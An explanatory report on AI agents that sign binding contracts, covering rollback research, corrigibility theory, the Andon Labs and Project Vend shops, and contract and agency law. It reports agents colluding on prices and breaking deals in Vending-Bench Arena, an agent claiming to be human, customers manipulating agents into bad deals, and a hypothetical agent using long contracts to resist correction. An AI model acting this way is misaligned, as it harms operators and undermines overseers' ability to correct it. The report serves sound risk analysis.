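# Binding contracts made by AI agents: limiting and undoing commitments that outlast the agent's correction

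## Why stopping an agent does not end its contracts

Businesses now let AI agents buy goods, book services and write to suppliers for them. A business can stop an agent in minutes, but some of the contracts the agent made bind the business for months or years. Turning off a faulty program usually prevents further harm, except when the program has made a bad contract. The supplier, landlord or employee on the other side still has a claim against the business, so the contract keeps costing money.

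### The agent and its operator

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions itself. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. The model produces text, and the scaffolding turns the text into a web search, an email or a purchase. One system may contain several sub-agents and can run with little or no human oversight. According to NIST's announcement of a standards programme for agents, they can already work for hours on their own, manage email and calendars, and shop for goods.

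In August 2026 Mercury, which provides cards and financial software to businesses, began offering payment cards for AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), a person creates the card, and the agent can then buy things without anyone approving each transaction. The business sets the budget, the merchants and the spending categories. Mercury declines any purchase outside those limits, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Mercury's chief executive, Immad Akhund, said that customers had already been manually giving agents ordinary virtual cards. JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with customers' own cards, even when the customers have given them the card details, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

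A card limit caps what an agent can pay, but not what it can promise. An agent with an email account can write "we accept your quotation" to a supplier, and the quotation may be for a year-long contract worth many times the card limit. Some operators will also connect the agent to an electronic signature service, or to the purchasing system that issues the firm's orders. In practice, an agent may be able to sign for the firm just because it has access to an account from which other people are used to receiving agreements.

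One firm can train an agent's model, another can issue its card, and a third can put it to work. According to Mercury's help page *Agent cards*, Mercury does not build agents, and each business builds and runs its own. The operator is the person or firm that deploys the agent and is bound by its agreements. For example, an AI agent manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company Andon Labs signed the shop's three-year lease, Blooloop reports, and formally employs the two workers the agent hired, according to Fortune (2026).

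A commitment is a promise or position that another party can enforce, or that costs money to leave. Correction means stopping, re-instructing, retraining or replacing an agent after someone has found a fault in it. NIST's notice uses the phrase "external state" for persistent changes outside the agent system. Commitments are changes of this kind, with the added difficulty that someone else has a right to them.

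### Three things people call undoing

Suppose a small chain of cafés lets an agent order its coffee. The chain needs 40 kg a month, but an extra zero in the agent's instructions makes that 400.

| Time | What happens | The agent | The order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 10:00 | The agent accepts a roaster's quotation by email: 400 kg a month for twelve months at $12 a kilo | Running | Binding, $57,600 in all |
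| Thursday, 9:00 | A manager reads the delivery schedule and notices the quantity | Running, and able to order more | Binding |
| Thursday, 9:10 | The manager switches the agent off and withdraws its card and email access | Stopped | Binding |
| Thursday, 15:00 | An engineer restores Sunday's copy of the agent's memory and corrects the instruction | Repaired | Binding |
| First of the next month | The roaster delivers 400 kg and sends an invoice for $4,800 | Repaired | Eleven deliveries to come |

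By Thursday afternoon the chain has stopped the agent from placing another bad order and has restored its internal state, meaning the memory, settings and instructions from which it works. But the chain still owes $51,840 over the year for coffee it does not need. Only the roaster's consent, a term in the contract or a rule of law can release it from that obligation. The chain controls none of these on Thursday, though it could have asked for the term on Monday.

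Software research has concentrated on the parts that the operator controls, and has made little progress even there. In *Always-On Agents* (2026), Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory, task lists and permissions from one session to the next. They separate three operations that researchers tend to count together: reverting a fact in the agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task of several steps, and reversing an effect that has already happened outside, such as a payment. Only 27 of the works offer any rollback, all from 2025 or later, and none of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. The number that can reverse outside effects, the hardest of the three operations, is almost certainly lower than 27. In its January 2026 notice, NIST asked developers how far they use "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" in practice,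 which suggests that the agency did not have a settled answer either.

Ding and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep acting under delegated authority after the operator has shut down the agent that created them. An operator who closes the main program but leaves its sub-agents and access keys alone may therefore have stopped less than they think. One proposed remedy is to make a sub-agent's authority expire automatically within a fixed time after its parent stops responding.

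Restoring an agent from a backup can also add commitments. Sunday's copy of the café agent's memory has no record of Monday's order, so the restarted agent may see low stock and order again, this time in the right quantity but in addition to the wrong order. Ding and colleagues report a related failure with payments, in which a restarted agent generates its request again in slightly different form, and the receiving system treats it as new and carries it out a second time. The remedy they describe is to record irreversible effects and replay the record instead of issuing the request again. The operator must therefore keep the list of what the agent has agreed to somewhere that a restore does not overwrite.

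### Corrigibility, and what it leaves out

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have worked on correction for over a decade, but mostly with worries other than contracts in mind. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four requirements for an agent to count as corrigible, or open to outside correction. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least report the breakage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or creates new agents.

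The definition addresses the worry that a system might resist correction. In 2015, a programmer who found a bug could simply stop the system and change it. A more capable system that maximises a score (its utility function) would by default have a reason to prevent this, because it will usually score higher if it keeps running with its present goals.

Soares and colleagues studied a small model of the problem. The agent acts, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts once more. Write U_N for the utility function that describes the agent's normal task and U_S for one that rewards shutting down. A proposal called utility indifference combines them:

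- without a press, U = U_N;
- after a press, U = U_S + f(a), where a is the agent's first action and f(a) = E[U_N, given no press, after a] − E[U_S, given a press, after a].

The term f(a) compensates the agent for exactly what it loses by being stopped. The agent then shuts down on request and will not sacrifice any performance on its task to change the odds of a press. But the expected value of every first action now equals its value on the assumption that nobody presses the button, so the agent plans as if it will never be shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing control software for heavy machinery. It would not make even a small sacrifice to ensure that the machines obey a stop command. The agent can also gain odd reasons to stop itself. Suppose a coin is worth 10 on heads and nothing on tails. An agent that merely watches the coin expects 5, while an agent that builds an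 arm to press its own button on tails expects 10, because it counts only the case where the button is not pressed.

The machinery result also applies to contracts. Suppose the roaster offers a fixed one-year contract at $11.99 a kilo, or an order that the cafés can cancel monthly at $12.00. If nobody ever stops the agent, and the offers are otherwise equal, the fixed contract is better by a cent a kilo. The indifferent agent takes it, however large the bill would be after a shutdown. Agents built on language models do not maximise a written formula, so the theorem does not predict their behaviour. But their instructions can easily leave out the chance that the operator will want to stop, as an instruction to get the lowest price per kilo does.

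Later work has fixed part of this problem. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt describe a variant called causal indifference, which gives the agent a reason to be ready for shutdown and to avoid creating sub-agents that resist correction. They also ask that shutdown itself cause no harm. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists the same requirement, along with keeping people informed enough to know when to ask for a shutdown, and offers a method that can be applied to any goal.

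Suppose the café agent meets every condition. On Thursday it stops at once, explains the error and hands over its records, but the coffee is still coming. All four parts of the 2015 definition concern the programmers' power over the system, and none deals with the roaster. His claim is against the café chain, and nothing the agent hands over can discharge it.

The requirement of harmless shutdown comes closest to taking outsiders into account, but Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that it is unclear what "shut down" should mean for an agent that has begun to put up a building. If the agent drops the controls of its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it first takes down what it has built, part of it must keep running for hours or days. Contracts pose the same choice. An agent that keeps running to cancel orders and answer suppliers is still writing emails in the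 operator's name, even though the operator has reason to distrust it.

One could also read the duty to preserve the programmers' ability to correct the system as including the operator's freedom to back out of commitments. On that reading, a corrigible agent would prefer the cancellable coffee. That preference seems sensible, but it needs a limit. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend to keep itself stoppable, and they reject "at all costs" because an agent could then waste any amount on checking and rechecking. An agent that refused every binding agreement would be equally useless as a buyer. How much extra to pay for the right to cancel is a business decision that the operator has to make before the agent starts shopping.

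### What makes a commitment hard to leave

Ding and colleagues treat a payment, a sent message or a record in another firm's system as an effect that the agent has had on the world but does not own. The operator owns the agent's memory and can overwrite it, but these effects often cannot be literally undone because the money or message is now in someone else's account or inbox. Most of the examples Ding and colleagues give are completed actions like these. Leases, jobs and hedges are also partly under other parties' control, but they are hard to leave for other reasons.

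Under a lease or employment contract, the operator owes rent or wages period after period, and the landlord or worker has made plans that depend on that money. The operator must keep paying even if it no longer has any use for the premises or the worker. The amount left to pay shrinks as the months pass, and a new tenant may take over part of the rent.

A hedge is an open position, a contract that fixes a price in advance to protect against market moves. Suppose the café agent fixes a price of $3.00 a pound for 50,000 pounds of beans. If the market falls to $2.70 by Thursday, getting out costs about $15,000. At $2.40 it would cost $30,000, and if the price recovers, it would cost nothing. The operator may be able to get out within the hour, but nobody could have known on Monday what that would cost. The cost keeps changing with the market after the agent is switched off, and the agent may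 have been the only thing monitoring it.

A payment is a completed transfer, so the operator has nothing left to perform, and the loss cannot exceed the sum paid unless the payment has caused further damage. It still counts as a commitment because reversing it takes effort and often money, and depends on the recipient, a bank or a court. The exit cost is the least the operator can pay to be free of a commitment on a given day. It tends to fall over time for a lease and can rise or fall for a hedge. For a payment, it depends on whether anyone will return the money.

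An operator who cannot erase an agent's action can sometimes offset its effects. Database engineers have long used a pattern called the saga, in which each step of a long transaction has a prepared compensating step. SagaLLM, a 2025 system by Chang and Geng, applies this pattern to AI agents. Ding and colleagues consider it the most principled response to outside effects, but they note that its weakness is assuming a compensating step exists. A program can request a refund or offer surplus coffee for resale, but it cannot ensure that the seller will agree or that a buyer will appear.

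Overwriting an agent's record may be enough to fix a wrong preference, but not a commitment, because the record that matters is the other party's copy. The survey criticizes the lack of rollback in agents, but considers whether developers rarely build it because most of what an agent stores is disposable and wrong preferences are easier to overwrite than to revert. Common tests of agents do little to expose the problem with commitments, since they count an irreversible payment as correct if it completes the task, even when the information behind it later turns out to be stale.

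Operators therefore need to know whether an agent's acts bind them, whether they could cancel a mistaken contract, and what they would still owe after stopping the agent. Those answers determine how long a contract the agent may sign, which actions should require a person's approval, and when the agent's authority should expire. Before the agent places its first order, operators need a plan for stopping it and unwinding its agreements.

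## What AI agents have ordered, hired and signed so far

Most of the public evidence about agents making commitments comes from experiments by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how AI agents run businesses, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Their agents have ordered stock, hired staff and bargained with customers and suppliers. Their bad deals have mostly been small and short-lived, partly because people signed the largest contracts themselves.

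### A shop with a three-year lease

Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed the three-year lease for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. They then handed the project to Luna, an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist (2026), the founders told Luna to use the company's credit card to create a shop, spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit, though they did not expect the business to be lucrative.

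Luna chose the shop's products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also posted job ads, interviewed applicants by phone and picked two full-time workers. One of them, Felix Johnson, took the job despite his initial worries about AI recruitment scams, Moneywise reports. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, and it promised in its launch post that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone, Fortune reports.

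Good Morning America reports that the rent is about $7,500 a month and that, in the shop's early days, Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. Three years' rent comes to about $270,000, nearly three times the sum Luna could spend. Andon Labs therefore took on the experiment's largest obligation before the agent had made any decisions.

In August 2026 Luna moved to dismiss one of the workers, who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna had written a lateness policy but forgotten it, and someone had to remind it. Luna warned the worker repeatedly before recommending dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Pandey in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Only the employer could end the contract, although headlines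 credited the firing to the AI.

The shop has not come close to covering its costs. A reporter from the news site SFGATE visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September and found no other customers. Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and revenue was well below what Andon Labs was paying to run the model, according to extracts in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The reporter thought people were rubber-stamping all of Luna's decisions. One clerk told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist.

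Andon Labs has since changed the model. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode from December 2, 2026, includes a visit to the shop, and its photograph of the tablet on the counter shows the name Claude Fable 5.2. Replacing a model is one of the strongest corrections an operator can make, but it doesn't change the lease, which runs until about 2029.

### Orders that were plainly wrong

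Some of the agents' bad commitments were simple errors that nobody on the other side tried to cause. Luna's best-known error is in the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* also mentions large unnecessary orders. Claw Times, citing Business Insider, reports that Luna got the staffing wrong for the day after the grand opening and had to email employees to ask whether anyone could come in. The staffing mistake created no binding commitment, but it shows that an agent can hire people correctly and then lose track of what it hired them to do.

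Andon Labs ran a similar experiment in Stockholm. The company signed a lease for a space at Norrbackagatan 48 (Lukas Petersson, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*), then gave the space to an agent called Mona. The café opened on April 18, 2026. Mona set the menu, hired staff, and manages the ordering, finances and supplier contracts, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026).

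In its first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen has no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. After noticing that fresh tomatoes were spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches that call for fresh tomatoes. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". These details come from Andon Labs' account, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

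The staff caught these errors as soon as the goods arrived, because they knew the kitchen had no stove. Each error also affected only one order. If Mona had made the same mistake in a supply contract, the eggs would have kept coming every week even after the staff explained the problem, like the coffee in the earlier example.

The operator's way out differs a good deal between these commitments:

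| Commitment | The agent's part | The people's part | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease on Andon Market | None; it took over afterwards | The founders signed | The landlord's consent, a new tenant, or an early-exit term if the lease has one |
| Two shop jobs | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Andon Labs is the employer | Dismissal, which happened once |
| Candles and other shop stock | Chose and ordered | People rubber-stamp Luna's decisions, by SFGATE's account | A return if the seller accepts one; otherwise a sale at a discount |
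| Artists' goods on consignment | Agreed the deals | Clerks handle the goods | Usually the return of whatever has not sold |
| Lease on the Stockholm café | None; it took over afterwards | Andon Labs signed | As for the San Francisco lease |
| Eggs and canned tomatoes | Ordered | Staff received them and objected | Little for the eggs, since few sellers take back fresh food |

The consignment deals are the easiest of these to leave. In *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the shop opened, Luna lists these deals with local artists among its achievements. The artist normally owns the goods until a customer buys them, and the shop can return whatever doesn't sell. If Luna had taken its candles on consignment, the shop could have returned the surplus, losing little more than shelf space. The post shows that an agent can obtain flexible terms, though it does not suggest that Luna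 chose consignment for its flexibility.

Buying the right amount of stock is hard for agents in simulations too. In *AutoVend*, a test published in October 2026, one agent manages 20 vending machines in factories, offices, homes and other places, all supplied from one warehouse. Demand differs from site to site, and each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than a conventional program with fixed stock-control rules. An operator who only needs machines refilled may therefore do better with the conventional program, which also cannot be persuaded to buy anything else.

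### Customers who talked the agent into bad deals

Agents have also made bad deals because people asked them to. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, lost money. Employees goaded it into selling them goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Anthropic recalls in the second *Project Vend* report (2025) that the agent also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

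For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius software for keeping customer records and added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Some decisions were still poor. According to The Decoder, the shop made over 40% on stress balls but lost 50% on branded hats.

One employee nevertheless persuaded the improved agent to agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed immediately. The Decoder calls this a futures contract, though a private agreement of this kind is usually called a forward contract. The deal ran into a 1958 US statute that bans trading in onion futures. The ban is aimed at exchanges, so it might not have covered a private deal for real onions, and an operator could not count on it to escape such a contract.

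The onion deal is a small example of the open position described earlier, because a fall in the price before January would have left the shop committed to paying too much, but selling a tungsten cube too cheaply loses a fixed amount once. Customers got both deals through ordinary conversation, without breaking into any system or stealing a password.

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal also manipulated an AI-run vending kiosk in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. One agent ran the kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000, and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish. The second agent did not prevent the losses, perhaps because a supervisor built on a similar model can fall for the same arguments. The kiosk lost only hundreds of dollars because the agents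 were spending a small balance and giving away goods they already had. A balance would not have limited the onion contract in the same way, because the agent could promise in December to pay money it did not yet have.

Andon Labs reports in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its real vending agents regularly put pleasing customers before profit and struggled with long-term planning and general judgment. None made a meaningful profit, even though the company's team often stepped in. Error and manipulation overlap here, because an agent that is too eager to please will give things away to a customer who is only being friendly, and a customer trying to exploit it will find the same weakness sooner.

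The two causes still call for different precautions. An agent that misreads a delivery schedule may order too much or too little, and the seller may query a strange quantity. Someone manipulating the agent will always push in the direction that costs the operator money, and will usually ask for as much as the agent can give. To estimate what a hostile customer could extract, the operator therefore has to look at the largest deal the agent can make, because past losses from honest mistakes are a poor guide.

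### Agents bargaining with other agents

The other party to a deal may also be an agent. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers for one week in a Craigslist-like marketplace for the company's San Francisco staff. The 69 participants each had a budget of $100 and offered more than 500 items in total. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*.

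*Anthropic's AI Agents Close 186 Real Deals for $4K+* explains that Anthropic ran four versions of the marketplace and that employees honoured the deals from only one. The agreements that agents reached in the other three bound nobody. Even the real deals were simple exchanges between colleagues, who owed each other nothing once the goods and money had changed hands. The experiment therefore provides some evidence about how well agents bargain, but very little about long contracts.

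The experiment shows how an operator can get a poor deal without noticing. Some participants had an agent based on Opus, the more capable Claude model, and others had one based on the smaller Haiku. Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $22. The people with the weaker agents did not clearly notice their disadvantage. A loss of that proportion hardly matters on a $22 item but might on a two-year supply contract, and an operator who has not noticed a bad price has no reason to stop the agent from agreeing to another.

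Petersson and Backlund also built a simulation of a vending business, *Vending-Bench* (2025), to test whether models stay coherent over long periods. Each task is simple, but the models they tested often performed worse as the simulation went on. The current version covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

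*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending business. The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days' fees. It finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email, across 3,000 to 6,000 messages in all. Its instructions stress that payments are irreversible and that it must act without asking a user. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the table with an average of $11,181.87, according to TechFeed. Models have become much better at running this kind of business since Claudius sold tungsten at a loss.

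A competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents in the same location and lets them email, trade with and pay one another. In a round on July 24, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The models began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 and, when the others agreed, cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

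Sol behaved as though promises carried little risk. That is true in the simulation, where no rival can sue, but a real supplier could. A high balance in Vending-Bench is therefore good evidence that a model can buy and sell, but weak evidence that it will be careful with binding promises. The behavior that earns a high score could even harm an operator, since a model that abandons an agreement whenever a better price appears may leave the operator to pay for the breach. The price agreement itself would be worse still, because in most countries competitors who fix prices break the law whether or not they keep to the deal.

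### Long contracts as a defence against correction

An agent with the motive to resist correction, described earlier, might also choose a long contract to make itself harder to correct. If only the agent knows how to manage a complicated set of agreements, the operator may hesitate to switch it off. Even if the operator does switch it off, the contracts still commit the operator to the old plan. For example, a café agent that favoured one roaster could sign with him for three years, and its replacement would have to keep buying his coffee.

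None of the episodes above is evidence that an agent used contracts to protect itself. The candles and eggs look like ordinary mistakes, an employee suggested the onion contract, and people signed both leases. But the agents had few chances to do so. Most were buying stock for immediate delivery, with staff close by, and none had to choose between a long lease and a short one. An agent inclined to protect itself this way could have run Andon Market for months without anyone discovering that inclination.

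A long contract would not be enough to show the motive, because an agent may have many good reasons to sign one, such as a supplier's discount or the operator's request for a secure supply. Ignoring the chance of being stopped would not be enough either. The indifferent agent described earlier takes a fixed contract to save a cent a kilo, and would do so whether or not anyone planned to correct it.

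A researcher could separate these explanations by changing only what the agent knows about the future. Suppose the café agent can buy coffee at $12 a kilo on either a fixed one-year contract or one it can cancel monthly. In half the trials, it also reads an email from the manager, who plans to review its orders next month and will probably cut them. A sensible buyer would choose the monthly contract more often after reading the email, and an indifferent agent would not change its choice. If the agent instead chose the fixed contract more often, good purchasing could not easily explain the change. That explanation would be even weaker if the agent also left the contract's length out of its report to the manager.

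An agent's written reasoning might reveal its motive more directly. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Fable 5 noting in the Arena that a plan was "technically collusion". It then went ahead with the plan, and it was the only agent to initiate price collusion in those five runs. The aim seems to have been higher margins, and the quoted passages do not mention avoiding correction. But they show that a model may write down an objection to its own plan and still carry it out. A note in a purchasing agent's log about signing before a review would be similarly informative. The absence of such a note would be weaker evidence, because a model does not always write down why it acts.

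Evidence from real businesses may come soon. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a waitlisted research preview of the platform it uses to run its own shops. Pion gives agents email, phone and banking so they can run other people's companies, some of which will need premises, staff and regular suppliers.

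## Establish whether the agent's acts bind the operator

In the United States and many other countries with electronic commerce laws, an operator usually can't escape a bad order just because no person approved it, the agent broke its instructions, or someone had already switched the agent off. The outcome depends mainly on what the seller could reasonably believe when the order arrived.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

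A contract normally needs an offer from one side and an acceptance from the other. An agent can send either, so the operator first needs to know whether a message counts as an offer or acceptance when nobody at the business has read it. US lawmakers settled this when most ordering programs followed fixed rules. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs did or what terms they reached. A program and a person can also form one.

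According to the official comment on section 14, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine", so the machine itself need not intend anything. On this view, the café chain supplied the intention when it set its agent to buy coffee. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from their conduct, such as an exchange of emails about prices.

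The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule. It covers any program used to start or answer a transaction without a person's review at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough to include modern AI agents. Nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because such a program helped form it, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. Congress left the courts to decide when an action is attributable.

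UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, took the same approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed the actions that formed it. Other objections remain open, including that the parties had agreed to require human involvement, as UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the law. If the café chain and its roaster had agreed in advance that only a manager could accept a quotation, the agent's email on Monday might not have bound either party.

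### Whose act it is

Attribution is the legal rule that treats a system's action as the action of a particular person. Article 7 of the Model Law sets out how to apply it:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure decides.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough, on its own, to prevent attribution.

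An agreed procedure can be simple. For example, the chain and the roaster might agree that an order counts as the chain's only if it carries a code that a manager holds. The procedure can also come from the rules of a trading platform that both have joined. Operators may soon have standard wording to copy, because in July 2026 UNCITRAL told its staff to work with the European Law Institute on model terms for automated contracting, according to ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026), a report by a research centre that attended as an observer.

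Without an agreed procedure, a court has to identify the user, which can be hard when several firms were involved with the agent. UNCITRAL favors attributing the agent's action to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the type of contract and how the parties usually deal. For the coffee order, all of these point to the café chain, even if it didn't know about the particular email. In other cases, the factors can point to different parties. If a travel site supplies the agent, chooses its settings and earns a commission, and a customer types only "book me a week by the sea", the customer is probably still the user, but the site has had more control over the booking.

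Attribution determines who made a statement, but the statement's legal effect depends on other rules. The chain cannot disown the order for 400 kg by saying it expected 40 kg, though the law of mistake, or the Model Law's optional Article 8, may still release it. Under Article 10, a party that breaks a law or a contract cannot escape the consequences just because an automated system did it. The drafters avoided calling systems "autonomous" or their outputs "decisions" so that nobody would infer that the systems have a will of their own.

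A model law has no force until a country enacts it, and there is no clear sign that any country has enacted this one. UNCITRAL's overview of enactments, dated September 1, 2026, covers eleven model laws but has no column for automated contracting (UNCITRAL, 2026). A country could still have enacted it, because governments are only invited to report their enactments.

Mauritius has come close to enacting the UNCITRAL Model Law. In May 2026 its parliament passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which upholds contracts between automated systems, or between a system and a person, even if nobody reviewed the individual steps. But the act does not mention the Model Law and has no rule on attribution, and the government has yet to proclaim the date it takes effect. The Commonwealth also has a draft statute to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including the Model Law,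 according to the Canadian legal site Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. For now, an operator can use Article 7 of the Model Law as a pattern for its own contracts, but national law will decide a dispute.

### What courts and tribunals have decided

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerned a chatbot on the airline's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

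Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes the case as one in which software promised a price the airline did not want to offer. But the tribunal based its award on negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. A supplier suing over an AI agent's order would normally rely on contract law, and so would not have to prove that the operator was careless. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives operators little reason to expect that blaming the software will work.

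An older US decision, *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), is closer to the point. A federal appeals court held an insurer to a lapsed car policy that its computer had reinstated in error. The court reasoned that a computer acts only on the information and directions people give it. This is less true of an AI agent, whose replies nobody writes in advance, but the insurer had not foreseen its computer's mistake either.

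Rulings on AI agents' own purchases are harder to find. Baker McKenzie, summarising US law in mid-2026, notes that few judicial decisions mention AI agents explicitly, and cites none on whether an agent's purchase bound the business using it. It does describe Amazon's suit against Perplexity over access by Perplexity's AI browser agent, which shopped with customers' accounts. A district court temporarily barred the agent from password-protected parts of Amazon's site, and did not accept at that stage that an agent automatically inherits its user's permission to enter. The order was on hold pending an appeal when the firm wrote. If the reasoning survives, an agent's purchase could bind the buyer even though the agent had no right to be on the seller's site.

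California has also legislated against the "separate entity" argument. Under a 2025 statute, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute concerns claims for harm, so it does not directly help a supplier claiming the price of an order.

Some operators pay without disputing the commitment. Desai and Riedl cite a New York Times report about the founder of an online company who honoured the wrong prices its AI tools had quoted to customers. Small errors will often end this way because a lawsuit costs more than the discount, which may be one reason there are so few rulings.

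### Limits that the seller does not know about

Most operators give an agent some private limit, such as a maximum price. The law on human agents helps show whether that limit protects the operator. It distinguishes two kinds of authority.

Actual authority covers what the principal, the person the agent acts for, has allowed, including whatever the agent reasonably understands the instructions to cover. Desai and Riedl give the example of a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because the manager stressed the urgency and set no price. An instruction to "keep the cafés stocked" could similarly authorise more than its writer had in mind.

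An agent has apparent authority when the other party reasonably believes it is authorised to act, even if the principal has privately forbidden the deal. That belief must come from something the principal said or did, such as giving the agent a job title or paying for its earlier orders. A buyer who tells an employee to spend no more than $5,000, but lets her deal with suppliers as "head of purchasing", may have to honour a $20,000 order. Desai and Riedl explain that the law protects the supplier because, if principals could disown their agents' deals at will, they would keep the profitable ones and reject the rest, and nobody would want to deal with an agent.

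### The dispute over agency law

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, agency is a relationship to which both sides consent, and a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it. Lawyers disagree about whether courts should still apply the rules on authority to AI agents by analogy.

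Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to AI agents because it disciplines people partly through consequences. A human agent who exceeds her authority may become liable for the deal, lose pay or face punitive damages, but these penalties don't deter software. Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve. For example, a seller's ordering interface can refuse transactions outside set limits, which is more reliable than threatening the agent with penalties afterwards.

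On the other side, Desai and Riedl quote a call by legal commentators to take the word "agent" seriously in its legal and social sense. Samir Chopra and Laurence White had already made a detailed case for this in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*. If software is only a tool, each of its messages counts as the operator's own statement, however strange. Under the rules on authority, the operator would be bound only by orders that a reasonable seller would think the agent could agree to.

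The analogy to human agents could leave some sellers with no one to sue. A seller can usually claim personally against a human agent who had no authority, but a program has no money and cannot be a defendant. This objection is limited because apparent authority already protects a seller whose belief was reasonable and came from the operator's conduct. The sellers who would lose are those who should have asked about the agent's authority, or who relied only on the agent's own word.

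The two approaches differ most in that second group. A human agent cannot create authority just by claiming to have it. If an AI agent writes "I can approve purchases up to $50,000", a court applying agency rules would look for something the operator had done to support the claim. A court that treats the agent as a tool could find that the operator had made the statement. UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality, which fits the view that the message is the operator's own. Under the guide, Article 7 is not meant to displace the law of agency, but the example given is a person who uses a system on someone else's behalf.

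### A $20,000 order under a $5,000 limit

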